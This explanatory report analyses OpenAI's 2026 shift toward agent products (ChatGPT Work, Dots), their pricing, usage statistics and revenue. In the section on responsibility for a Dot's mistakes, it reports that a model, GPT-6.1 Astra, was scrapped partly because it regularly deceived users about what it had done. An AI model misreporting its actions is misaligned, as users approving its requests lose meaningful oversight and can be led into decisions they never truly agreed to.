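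The main release came on 9 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work as an agent that can use a person's apps and files, break a project into steps and work on it for hours. People who already had the Codex app received the new ChatGPT desktop app as an ordinary update, with Chat, Work and Codex side by side. OpenAI renamed the old desktop app ChatGPT Classic. It also began to retire Atlas and built a browser into the new app instead.

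Two of the three products in the memo merged, and the third closed. The merger included the underlying software as well as the menus. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), Codex, Work and Dots all run on the same harness, the software that passes files and results to the model and carries out its commands. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* is an account of OpenAI's September conference, published on the Chinese site ifeng.

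The application was meant to end fragmentation, but at first its parts did not work well together. Work on the web and on phones ran on OpenAI's computers, while Work in the desktop app could also use files on the customer's own machine. Conversations from the web and phone versions did not appear in the desktop app. OpenAI published an explanation, which the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted as an unsuccessful attempt to clarify the product.

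### What an agent does that a chat reply does not

ChatGPT Work can do parts of a job that a chat reply would leave to the user, because the customer connects it to other programs. Plugins let it read and write in services such as Gmail, Slack, SharePoint and Salesforce. On a desktop computer it can also click, type and move files in programs that have no plugin. The customer decides what it may open and which actions need approval.

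OpenAI's finance department uses ChatGPT Work for the month-end close, when accountants collect a month's transactions, check that the records agree and report the result. In a chat, ChatGPT could list the steps or write a spreadsheet formula. ChatGPT Work helps the team find the source data, move it into Excel or Google Sheets and reconcile the figures. Reconciling means comparing two records of the same money, such as the bank's and the company's, and tracing any difference. ChatGPT Work then makes slides and helps verify the results. OpenAI says this cut the close and related forecasting from days to hours.

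The example clearly shows what the agent is for, but it's weak evidence of how well it works. OpenAI was describing its own staff using its own product, and it didn't report how many errors the agent made or how long people spent checking. The same caution applies to the customer stories on OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work* page. In one, a manager at Virgin Atlantic says the agent took hours rather than weeks to go through competitors' customer journeys and build a dataset of where the airline was ahead or behind.

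An agent can also start work without a new request. With Scheduled Tasks, ChatGPT can check a set of websites every morning and send a report. In August, Plus and Pro subscribers got tasks that start when an email arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

Scheduled agents may matter more for Simo's aim than anything else in the release, because they use compute even on days when their owners never open the app. In a chat, ChatGPT uses compute only when somebody types, so heavy use depends on the user having time and ideas. If each scheduled run took as many tokens as the average agent task priced earlier, one run a day would cost about $2.70 a month at GPT-6.1 Sol's list prices with heavy caching, or about $15 without it. Someone who set up a single daily report in August and then forgot about it could be a high-compute user by December.

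### Brockman takes over from Simo

Simo, whose title was by then "CEO, AGI deployment", went on medical leave in April and missed most of this work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, was already leading the superapp overhaul, initially on a temporary basis, while Simo was to handle the new product's distribution. When her leave began, Brockman took over all product strategy.

On 9 July, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, Simo announced that she was stepping down. She said her postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that affects heart rate, blood flow and energy, had become severely worse and that recovery would take longer than she had expected. She had been diagnosed in 2019. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* that she stayed on as a part-time adviser.

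OpenAI divided Simo's duties between Brockman, Friar and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and did not plan to hire a successor. CNBC called Brockman the company's new second-in-command, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Both accounts of her departure still describe her as head of applications, so her April title seems to have been little noticed outside the company.

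The direction she announced in March therefore didn't depend on her staying. Her share of the finished product is harder to judge. She argued publicly for a ChatGPT that gets things done unprompted and explained the superapp to staff, but Brockman ran the project from its first weeks and made the later decisions about plans and limits while she was not in the post.

### DevDay and the arrival of Dots

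OpenAI announced its next set of tools on 29 September at DevDay, its annual conference for developers in San Francisco. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) counts more than 20 major announcements and describes ChatGPT as a "shared surface" for people and agents. In *Vibe Check*, a hands-on review of the launches, Shipper (2026) sums up OpenAI's aim as making ChatGPT an "operating system for work".

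Several of the launches were ordinary office software. ChatGPT Space holds a team's files and projects. Colleagues and agents can edit shared documents there, which OpenAI calls Pages, and since October they can also edit shared slide decks. A Meetings plugin takes notes on calls. According to *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026), people can also mention ChatGPT in a Slack or Microsoft Teams channel, where colleagues without a ChatGPT licence can use it too.

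Dots got most of the attention. A Dot is an agent with its own cloud computer, a memory of earlier conversations and an ongoing assignment. Its owner gives it a name and a cartoon shape, connects it to apps and tells it what it may do on its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reports that it contacts the owner only when something needs review or attention. Dots differ mostly in duration from ChatGPT Work, which takes on projects. A Dot's responsibility may never end, as when it watches an internet bill for price rises.

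Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tested a Dot before the launch. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy. It also helped him complete a form for an insurance broker by finding his lease, looking things up on city websites and checking budget documents, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

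Filling in the insurance form is a more modest achievement than closing a company's books, but Newton is a journalist with no product to sell, and many people would recognise the task. The answers were easy to understand but scattered across several places. A chatbot could have explained every question on the form, but Newton would still have had to find the lease himself. After limited testing, he was more impressed with Dots than with the rival agents he had tried.

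### Who could use a Dot, and when

At launch, OpenAI offered Dots to adults on Business Premium and on its Pro plans, which by then started at $100 a month. Enterprise customers could try them in beta. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Forlini suggested that strict privacy law there might be the reason, since Dots probably collect a lot of data as they learn.

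In early November, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, explained that OpenAI had started with expensive plans because the features were "compute-heavy", and said a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. A month later, the company said it had one. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI began sending some of a Dot's tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in its own test, LifeVal.

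A saving of that size would easily determine which plans can include an agent. Suppose a Dot's work costs OpenAI $70 a month on GPT-6 Astra. A $100 subscription would cover that, but OpenAI would lose $50 on a $20 one. At one-seventh of the cost, the same work would cost $10, and the $20 subscription would be profitable. The $70 is invented, and the ratio comes from OpenAI's own benchmark, but the order in which the plans got Dots fits this arithmetic.

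On 2 December, nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. It also added Business Standard, opened the service to the European countries it had left out and switched Dots on by default for Enterprise (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that some Plus subscribers had already tested Dots in November.

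| Plan | US price per month | Where ChatGPT Work runs | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Desktop app only | No |
| Go | $8 (January price) | Desktop app only | No |
| Plus | $20 | Desktop, web and phone | From 2 December |
| Pro 100, 200 and 500 | $100, $200 or $500 | Desktop, web and phone | From 29 September |
| Business Standard | $20 or $25 a seat | Desktop, web and phone | From 2 December |
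| Business Premium | $100 or $125 a seat | Desktop, web and phone | From 29 September |
| Enterprise | By negotiation | Desktop, web and phone | Beta from 29 September, on by default from 2 December |

### The $500 plan and the cut that OpenAI cancelled

Each plan includes an allowance for Work and Codex, and harder tasks use more of it. Subscribers who run out can wait for the allowance to reset or, on eligible plans, buy credits. OpenAI thus charges a flat fee up to a limit and then charges for extra use, so it no longer has to choose between losing money on its heaviest users and stopping them in the middle of a task.

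At DevDay the company added Pro 500, a $500-a-month plan. According to ifeng, its allowance is 25 times that of Plus. It also costs 25 times as much, so there was no bulk discount at launch. It did add Ultrafast, a setting that runs GPT-6 Astra up to eight times faster.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would halve the Work and Codex allowance on the $200 plan from 30 October, without lowering the price. An early version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* said the lower allowance reflected "our increasingly efficient models", meaning that subscribers could get as much done with less. Forlini thought the company was pushing its heaviest users toward the $500 plan. The cut would affect some of the people whose use of ChatGPT came closest to what Simo had asked for.

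OpenAI cancelled the cut on 29 October, the day before it was due to reach existing subscribers. New $200 subscribers, who had been on the lower allowance for up to a month, had theirs doubled to match that of existing $200 subscribers. OpenAI also doubled the allowances on the $100 and $500 plans, as the current Pro plan page confirms, and left Plus unchanged. It gave no reason for the reversal. Cheaper models may have made the cut unnecessary, and OpenAI was in a price war with Anthropic, which made it a bad time to upset $200 subscribers.

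If the figure of 25 applied to Work and Codex, Pro 500 has since included 50 times the Plus allowance for 25 times the price. Heavy users now get more for each dollar than light ones. But Ultrafast on GPT-6 Astra uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate, so a Pro 500 subscriber who used only Ultrafast would get about six times as much work done as a Plus subscriber using the same model at standard speed.

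### What was left for everyone else

Free and Go users can use Work and Codex in the desktop app, and ChatGPT inside Microsoft Word. Since August, free users have been able to keep three scheduled tasks active, each running at most once a day. In October they also got a new chat model, GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest in its family, while Plus subscribers got the stronger GPT-6 Sol.

Most heavy use still requires a paid plan. Someone who only has a phone can't use ChatGPT Work on a free account. Free and Go users can't set up a task that starts when an email arrives, or have ChatGPT Work log in to a website to book an appointment or renew a passport. Space, which includes shared documents and slides, is also limited to Pro and business customers.

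Simo wanted 900 million people to use ChatGPT as a productivity tool. About 6.6 per cent of them were paying in February, but the share who could have a Dot in December was smaller, because Go subscribers could not. OpenAI also limited Dots to adults, which excluded roughly 100 million users under 18. In September, the company said it had 1.2 billion weekly users and that just over 35 million of them, or about 3 per cent, were building with Work and Codex.

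By December, OpenAI had made high-compute use possible for anyone with a suitable computer but had built its best tools for people who pay. That made sense for a company short of chips, but it was a much smaller project than the one Simo described if she meant all 900 million users. If she meant only paying "customers", the word PYMNTS used, OpenAI came close to offering all of them an agent within nine months.

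Altman said at DevDay that people should expect a mass-market version for "billions of people someday". Meta already offers its agent, Muse, for free, and Mark Zuckerberg has said the company will fund it by taking a cut of transactions. This might suit agents better than advertising does. OpenAI has some of the systems it would need to do the same, since Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. But the company pulled back from its own checkout in March after few sellers joined, and it has not said it will fund free Dots this way.

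### Gruber's objection to the superapp

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, attacked the superapp within two weeks of the memo. In *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI’s ‘CEO of Applications’* (2026), he called it a "dumb" idea of the kind he would expect from someone who had run the Facebook app. He thought Facebook had let its quality slip to raise revenue and had kept its users because people stay on a worsening social network when everyone they know is there. ChatGPT has no such hold on its users, and Gruber wrote that "People will just switch" if OpenAI makes it worse.

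Gruber based his prediction about quality on Simo's career, since there was no product yet to judge. In her memo, Simo gave quality as a reason for the merger. The desktop app that OpenAI released keeps Chat separate from Work and Codex, so a person who wants a recipe can ignore the other two. The confusion over where Work conversations were stored is better evidence for Gruber's view, because it came directly from combining products that had been developed separately.

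His argument about switching was stronger. A question typed into ChatGPT works just as well in Claude or Gemini, and ChatGPT was already losing market share when he wrote. OpenAI argued for one application on the grounds that it could build better software with fewer products. Better software may attract customers, but it only indirectly gives them a reason to stay.

The agents may give users the reason to stay that ChatGPT lacked. A Dot that has spent six months learning how its owner answers email, and has access to her calendar and a dozen standing tasks, would be a nuisance to replace. A team that keeps its documents in Space has something closer to a true network effect, because one member can't leave without losing access to what the others are writing. But OpenAI built both mainly for paying customers, so Gruber's argument still applies to most of the 900 million users, who use the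 free version only to chat.

### Who answers for a Dot's mistakes?

A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can send an email or place an order itself. In March, Axios raised the question of who is responsible for what an agent does. Dots made that unsettled question an everyday one. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so people who have never signed up for ChatGPT will receive messages from somebody's agent.

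The company's main answer is to require the user's approval. Dots ask before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software, and owners can add other rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner agrees. Before the Meetings plugin takes notes, the user must tell everyone present and get their consent.

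Approval protects people from some mistakes and lets OpenAI argue that the user made the decision. Its value depends on whether the user understands what the agent is asking. The day before DevDay, OpenAI said it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. A user who approves a refund request based on a false summary has not given meaningful approval. Executives assured reporters that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which they considered much better behaved, but OpenAI has since moved some of the work to cheaper models, so the assurance no longer covers everything a Dot does.

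People also get tired of approving each request. When OpenAI relaxed the default permissions for new connections to ChatGPT's health feature in September, it explained that more than 70 per cent of the feature's users already let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. A Dot that stops for approval at every step saves its owner little work, but with fewer stops it can do more damage before anybody notices. OpenAI has an interest in agents that seldom stop, because an agent uses hardly any compute while it waits for an answer.

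## Did ChatGPT's users move from casual chat to work?

On ChatGPT's individual plans, the share of messages about work fell from about half in mid-2024 to about a third in September 2026. Most of that fall probably came before Simo's speech. But OpenAI's figure excludes Codex and company accounts, and it counts messages rather than compute. By September, just over 35 million people were using Codex or ChatGPT Work, so some of the work people used to do in chat may have moved to agents.

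### What people did with ChatGPT in 2025

The best account of ChatGPT's users before the speech is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard. It follows the product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted it. The sample covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A language model, not the researchers, read the messages and classified each one by whether it seemed likely to be part of somebody's job. OpenAI later published the model's instructions, which give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work.

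eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) sets out the study's daily totals. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day, more than tripling. Other messages rose from 238 million to 1.9 billion, an eightfold increase, so the work share fell from 47 to 27 per cent. People were doing much more work with ChatGPT, but they were adding other uses faster. The share fell among existing users as well as new ones, so the arrival of casual newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

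The most common requests were for practical guidance (28.3 per cent), writing (28.1 per cent) and information (21.3 per cent), according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Only 4.2 per cent of messages concerned programming. National Review reports that writing made up 40 per cent of work messages in June 2025. About two-thirds of all writing requests were to change text the user had supplied.

Even the work tasks were therefore mostly light, since rewording an email takes little compute. Simo needed people to use ChatGPT for more work tasks and for larger ones.

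Some messages outside work were productive too. About a tenth of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and a parent might use ChatGPT to plan a household budget. Simo asked for "productivity in general", which could include both. The share of messages about work is the best published measure of the change she wanted, but it would not capture a student who became a high-compute user by handing a research project to an agent.

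### The decline continued

OpenAI's economists began publishing regular statistics on ChatGPT's use, called Signals, in February 2026. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the statistics showed a steady decline in work-related messages from July 2024 to December 2025. About three weeks later, Simo told staff that ChatGPT would become a productivity tool, which meant reversing that trend.

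Axios noted that less work on personal accounts might mean fewer sales to employers, though more personal use could help the advertising business.

For the first release of Signals, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month from adults on consumer plans. A random sample that large would normally give the work share to within about 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI also added a little random noise to protect users' privacy, but neither sampling error nor the added noise could produce a fall of many points.

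OpenAI's next update, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), covered January to March and stated that the balance between work and other uses had "continued in line with past trends". The work share had been falling, so this probably means that it kept falling, although the update gives no figure. The update is weak evidence about the effect of Simo's speech, because only about two weeks of the quarter came after it.

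In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) was more encouraging, reporting that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. This finding compares two kinds of use in the same period, so it doesn't show whether people had changed their habits since 2024, despite the paper's title. OpenAI also wrote that people were "increasingly using the technology, particularly for professional pursuits", but didn't say what share of messages concerned work.

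OpenAI's October release extended Signals to September 2026, and this time the press covered the work share. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the share fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent. The data start in July 2024, so these are presumably the figures for the first and last months.

| Month | Work share, Chatterji and colleagues | Work share, Signals |
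|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 47% | |
| July 2024 | | 51.6% |
| June 2025 | 27% | |
| September 2026 | | 32.2% |

The table's two columns are not comparable, and each shows a large fall in the work share. The share rises from 27 to 32.2 per cent after June 2025 only if the columns are read as a single series, so that rise is not evidence that Simo's plan was working. The Signals figure was already higher in the summer of 2024, when the two estimates were only a month apart. OpenAI used the same instructions for both, at least in the first release of Signals, so the difference probably comes from the choice of messages or the model that classified them.

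### Where 37.3 per cent comes from

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) compares 37,845 Australian conversations with Signals and gives a third figure for the worldwide work share, 37.3 per cent. It does not specify the month.

It is probably an average over all the months then available. In the same comparison, writing accounts for 28.1 per cent of messages worldwide. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Signals figure for writing fell from well above that level to well below it, so 28.1 per cent is consistent with an average. Ma and colleagues consulted some of their other web sources in June 2026, so their Signals data probably ended no later than spring.

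If 37.3 per cent is an average, at most about 5 points of the 19-point fall came after Simo's speech. The share started at 51.6 per cent and fell steadily, so it must have been below 37.3 per cent by the last of the averaged months. It may even have risen a little since then. If it had fallen in a straight line and averaged 37.3 per cent, it would have been about 23 per cent in the final month, well below the level of September 2026.

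The same numbers would also fit a rapid fall that levelled off without any recovery. OpenAI has also moved from version 1.0 of the dataset to version 3.0, and may have revised the figures for older months. The safest conclusion is that most of the decline happened before Simo could have affected it.

### What people now ask about

The October release shows what work remained on the individual plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions was the largest activity in the United States, at 21.6 per cent of work requests. Requests for advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 per cent in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7 per cent.

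These are mostly conversations, which may be valuable but take far less compute than an agent's tasks. This evidence suggests that work on the individual plans was moving away from the kind of use Simo wanted.

The same is true of all messages combined. Practical advice was the most common use in the newest data, at 28.1 per cent, while writing had fallen to 21.4 per cent and coding help to 4.6 per cent. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) also reports that people now look things up about as often as they ask for help with writing.

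OpenAI thinks Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ordinary chat. That is a good explanation for the decline in coding help, since a programmer with Codex has little reason to paste faulty code into a chat window. The decline in writing is harder to explain this way. Some writing may have moved to ChatGPT Work, but the decline began long before that product existed.

Images and other media were the fastest-growing use worldwide in August. After OpenAI released a new image model in April, requests to make, analyse or find them reached 7.8 per cent of messages, and more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia. Making a picture usually takes more compute than writing a short answer, so someone who designs birthday invitations in ChatGPT uses more compute without doing more work. OpenAI could therefore increase the compute people use without making ChatGPT a productivity tool.

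There are also signs of deeper use at work. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for tasks outside their usual occupation and that some of these tasks become a regular part of how they use it. For example, a salesperson might start using ChatGPT to analyse her own data every month, which she did not do before. This is the best kind of evidence against Evans's suspicion that most people have no tasks to give ChatGPT, but it concerns people who already use it in their jobs.

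### Work that the figures leave out

These figures for the share of work use all cover only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which is their main weakness. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes Codex and enterprise use, and says it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical work.

An accountant with a Plus subscription might send ten messages a day, five of them about work. If her employer then buys ChatGPT Enterprise and she moves those five messages to her new account, the work share on her personal account drops from 50 per cent to zero, although she uses ChatGPT for work as much as before. Even if she then doubles her work use, the published figure would still show her as having stopped.

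Work moving to Codex and company accounts can explain only a small part of the decline up to the end of 2025. Codex had roughly half a million weekly users at the start of 2026, far too few to noticeably change the work share among more than 800 million people. ChatGPT had more than 9 million paying business users in February, about 1 per cent of its weekly total. If those people had once sent 5 per cent of all messages from personal accounts, all about work, and then all moved to company accounts, a work share of 50 per cent would fall only to about 47 per cent.

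By the autumn, many more people were using agents. OpenAI has published these counts:

| Date in 2026 | Users | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | 1.6 million a week | Codex |
| Mid-March | More than 2 million a week | Codex |
| September | Just over 35 million | ChatGPT Work and Codex together |

The September total is about 22 times the February one, but the two don't count the same thing. The September total includes users of ChatGPT Work, which did not exist until July, and may include people on company plans. If OpenAI added the user lists for Work and Codex together, it double-counted people who use both. OpenAI also described these people as "building with" Work and Codex, which leaves unclear how much they had to do to be counted.

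None of this could account for the rise from 2 million users to 35 million. Tens of millions of people evidently started using an agent within about six months of Simo's speech, but they were only about 3 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Their number is the strongest evidence that her plan had some effect.

That 3 per cent could have noticeably lowered the work share. Suppose they used to send 10 of every 100 messages, 8 of them about work, and that 40 of the 100 were about work overall. If all 8 moved to Codex, 32 of the remaining 92 messages would be about work, and the share would drop from 40 to 35 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the drop is as large as the whole decline that may have occurred since the speech. The fall before 2026 was a real change in what people did with ordinary ChatGPT, but any fall since then could be due entirely to people moving their work to an agent.

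### Messages are a poor measure of agents

People can use an agent for long tasks while sending few messages. Someone can ask ChatGPT Work for a market report in one sentence and leave it running for an hour, while a person deciding what to cook might send six messages in five minutes. A scheduled task runs without a new message. OpenAI's description of Signals lists Codex and enterprise use as exclusions but does not mention ChatGPT Work, so it is unclear whether the individual data include these requests. If they do, each request counts no more than a casual question.

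The difference could be large enough to reverse the result. At OpenAI's list prices, an agent task costs as much as 20 to 130 short chats. If 32 of 100 messages are about work, and one of those 32 starts a task that costs as much as 100 chats, work accounts for 66 per cent of the cost.

OpenAI has not published the share of ChatGPT's tokens used by agents, but figures exist for the model-routing service OpenRouter. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that agents used 21.5 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 76.8 per cent in September 2026. OpenRouter's customers pay for what they use and many are developers, so agents must account for a much smaller share of ChatGPT's tokens. Still, OpenRouter's figures show that compute can shift to agents within nine months, and a count of messages could miss such a shift completely.

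### From 900 million to 1.2 billion weekly users

ChatGPT also gained many users after the speech. OpenAI announced on 31 July that it had passed one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). On 29 September it announced 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

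ChatGPT's growth was oddly uneven, at about 20 million users a month between late February and the end of July, then about 100 million a month for two months. Students returning in September and the release of ChatGPT Work may have helped. OpenAI may also have changed how it counts users.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues on how OpenAI counted users. OpenAI identified logged-in users by their accounts and everyone else by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. A person with two accounts, or one who used ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in, could count twice. It is not clear when OpenAI began to include people who had not logged in, or whether it still counts this way. Radar Digital found no proof that OpenAI had manipulated the total, but the number of separate people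 is probably lower than 1.2 billion.

If most of the 300 million new users came for recipes and homework, the share of messages about work would fall even if existing users used ChatGPT for work as much as before. The number of work messages has almost certainly still grown. With a third more users and the same number of messages per user, it would fall only if the work share dropped by more than a quarter, and a drop from 37.3 to 32.2 per cent is about a seventh.

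OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also found that six months after signing up, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample covered accounts opened from mid-October 2025 and followed them until the end of May, so only people who joined by about the end of November could have reached six months. Much of that time fell before Simo's speech, and the 2025 study had already found that people did more with ChatGPT over time, so OpenAI can't credit the productivity plan with this pattern.

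The share of ChatGPT's weekly users who pay rose from between 6 and 7 per cent in February to about 8 per cent in early December, when OpenAI told reporters that over 100 million were paying customers, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Some of the new subscribers presumably came for Work, but others may only have wanted Go's higher limits.

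### A check from four countries

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't examine the messages behind it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories, containing 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Their paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, shares its main title with the 2025 study.

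About 21 per cent of the conversations in the study concerned work, and about 20 per cent concerned coursework. Personal use made up 55 to 64 per cent, depending on the country. These results support OpenAI's finding that most ChatGPT use is not for work.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study gives less support to the idea of a steep fall in work use. In India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the split between work and everything else had hardly changed since mid-2024, while work's share in OpenAI's worldwide data fell by 20 points in a year during that period. One likely reason is that few participants had salaried office jobs, so they had less office work to move elsewhere. They were recruited through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online jobs, and many were students. The study also counted whole conversations, while OpenAI counted single messages.

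Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 users' first three months of activity with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or thoughts rose by 13.7 percentage points overall, and rose for 81 per cent of users. The share in which they asked ChatGPT to carry out a task fell by 3 points. Practice alone did not teach these people to delegate, which is evidence against the theory that users will close the capability gap by themselves. But the records end in February 2026, a few weeks before Simo's instruction and months before ChatGPT Work, so they show the habits she wanted to change but not the effect of her instruction.

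Results depend heavily on whose conversations researchers collect. Ma and colleagues classified 61.1 per cent of their Australian conversations as work, three times the share in the four-country study. The conversations came from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot, and who may not be typical users. Neither sample can replace OpenAI's worldwide data.

### What would settle the question

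OpenAI could answer most of this question by following the same people across all its products. It could take a random sample of people who used ChatGPT in February 2026 and add up their chats, agent tasks and company account use each month. This would show whether they were doing more work with OpenAI's products or had only moved it from one product to another, and new users would not distort the result. OpenAI would need to report the compute used for work as well as the number of messages. It would also need to report figures for the typical user as well as the average, because a small group with very busy agents could double the average while the other 97 per cent carried on as before.

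Even a clear rise would not show that OpenAI's new tools had caused it, since people were already using ChatGPT more as they got used to it. The effect of Dots could be tested because Pro subscribers in the United States got them nine weeks before those in most of Europe. If use of compute for work rose faster among American subscribers during those weeks, and the two groups had followed similar trends before, Dots would be the likely reason. This comparison would cover only people who pay at least $100 a month. To test the effect on free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's audience, OpenAI would have to give Dots to a randomly chosen group and see how they used them.

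## Did the change bring in revenue, and what happened to the IPO?

OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly doubled after Simo's speech, from about $25 billion to about $50 billion, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a third. Most of the revenue increase came between July and September 2026. Sales then stalled about 20 per cent below the company's target. By that time Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, and OpenAI was planning its IPO for 2027 instead of late 2026. On 3 December Brockman told staff that revenue would replace weekly users as the company's main measure.

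### From $2 billion a month to $4 billion

In the spring OpenAI was taking in roughly $2 billion a month, according to the financial data firm PitchBook's *OpenAI the IPO that cannot afford to wait* (2026). Growth did not speed up immediately, and some shareholders were disappointed. Revenue rose 18 per cent, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the speech, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

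Revenue did much better in the third quarter. It grew by 50 per cent, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), and that growth would put it at about $10 billion. OpenAI had already told investors in August that growth had picked up since it released new models in July. ChatGPT Work also came out in July, so the quarterly totals can't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the agent.

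OpenAI's annualised revenue then levelled off at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to the Journal's sources, cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If that was 20 per cent below target, the target was about $62 billion.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November. This is a bad sign for a plan that depends on existing users doing more, although OpenAI had not yet given Dots to Plus subscribers. OpenAI had also doubled the allowances on its $100 and $500 plans at the end of October, so some of its heaviest users could use far more compute without paying more.

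The Journal's sources blamed the stall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised the way it operates a computer. The model's reception can fully explain the stall only if it was on sale for the whole two months. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, dates GPT-6.2's release to September, but OpenAI was still launching its new products on GPT-6 Astra on 29 September. Google and Amazon also released well-received models, but only in late November and early December, too late to explain much of the stall.

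The $50 billion figure should also be read with some caution. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates annualised revenue. Landymore reports that it combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage over a year, based on recent usage. If a company spends $1 million on tokens for a project during one busy month, a projection based on that month adds $12 million to annualised revenue, even if the project ends a week later.

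Actual revenue for the year will be much lower. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in 2026, according to 中财网's *OpenAI IPO前弃用户指标 全力以收入为北极星* (2026), a short Chinese news item. The first three quarters add up to about $22.4 billion, and a fourth at the November rate would bring the total to $34.9 billion by adding $12.5 billion, which is close to that forecast.

### Where the new money came from

Goria reports that OpenAI's 2 million business customers accounted for about 40 per cent of its revenue in June, and that the Financial Times thought the share could reach 50 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI later said its annualised enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter. That sounds like a success for Simo's demand for productivity "on the business front", but consumers and advertisers must also have contributed a lot of revenue.

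A rough calculation shows why. Four times the second quarter's revenue is about $27 billion, of which businesses contributed 40 per cent, or about $11 billion, and everyone else about $16 billion. If business revenue then doubled to $22 billion, the remaining $28 billion of the September total came from everyone else, an increase of about three-quarters in three months. This assumes that "business customers" and "enterprise" refer to the same sales, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

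New subscribers could account for much of that $12 billion. ChatGPT had 50 million consumer subscribers in February and about 100 million paying subscribers in December. At US prices, 50 million more subscribers would bring in $4.8 billion a year if they all chose Go and $12 billion if they all chose Plus. Some of the new subscribers joined before July or after September, so this calculation only shows that the amounts are plausible.

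### Revenue per user

Dividing revenue by weekly users gives a simple test of whether OpenAI was earning more from each person. In the spring, $2 billion a month came to $24 billion a year:

- $24 billion ÷ 900 million users = about $27 a year each
- $50 billion ÷ 1.2 billion users = about $42 a year each

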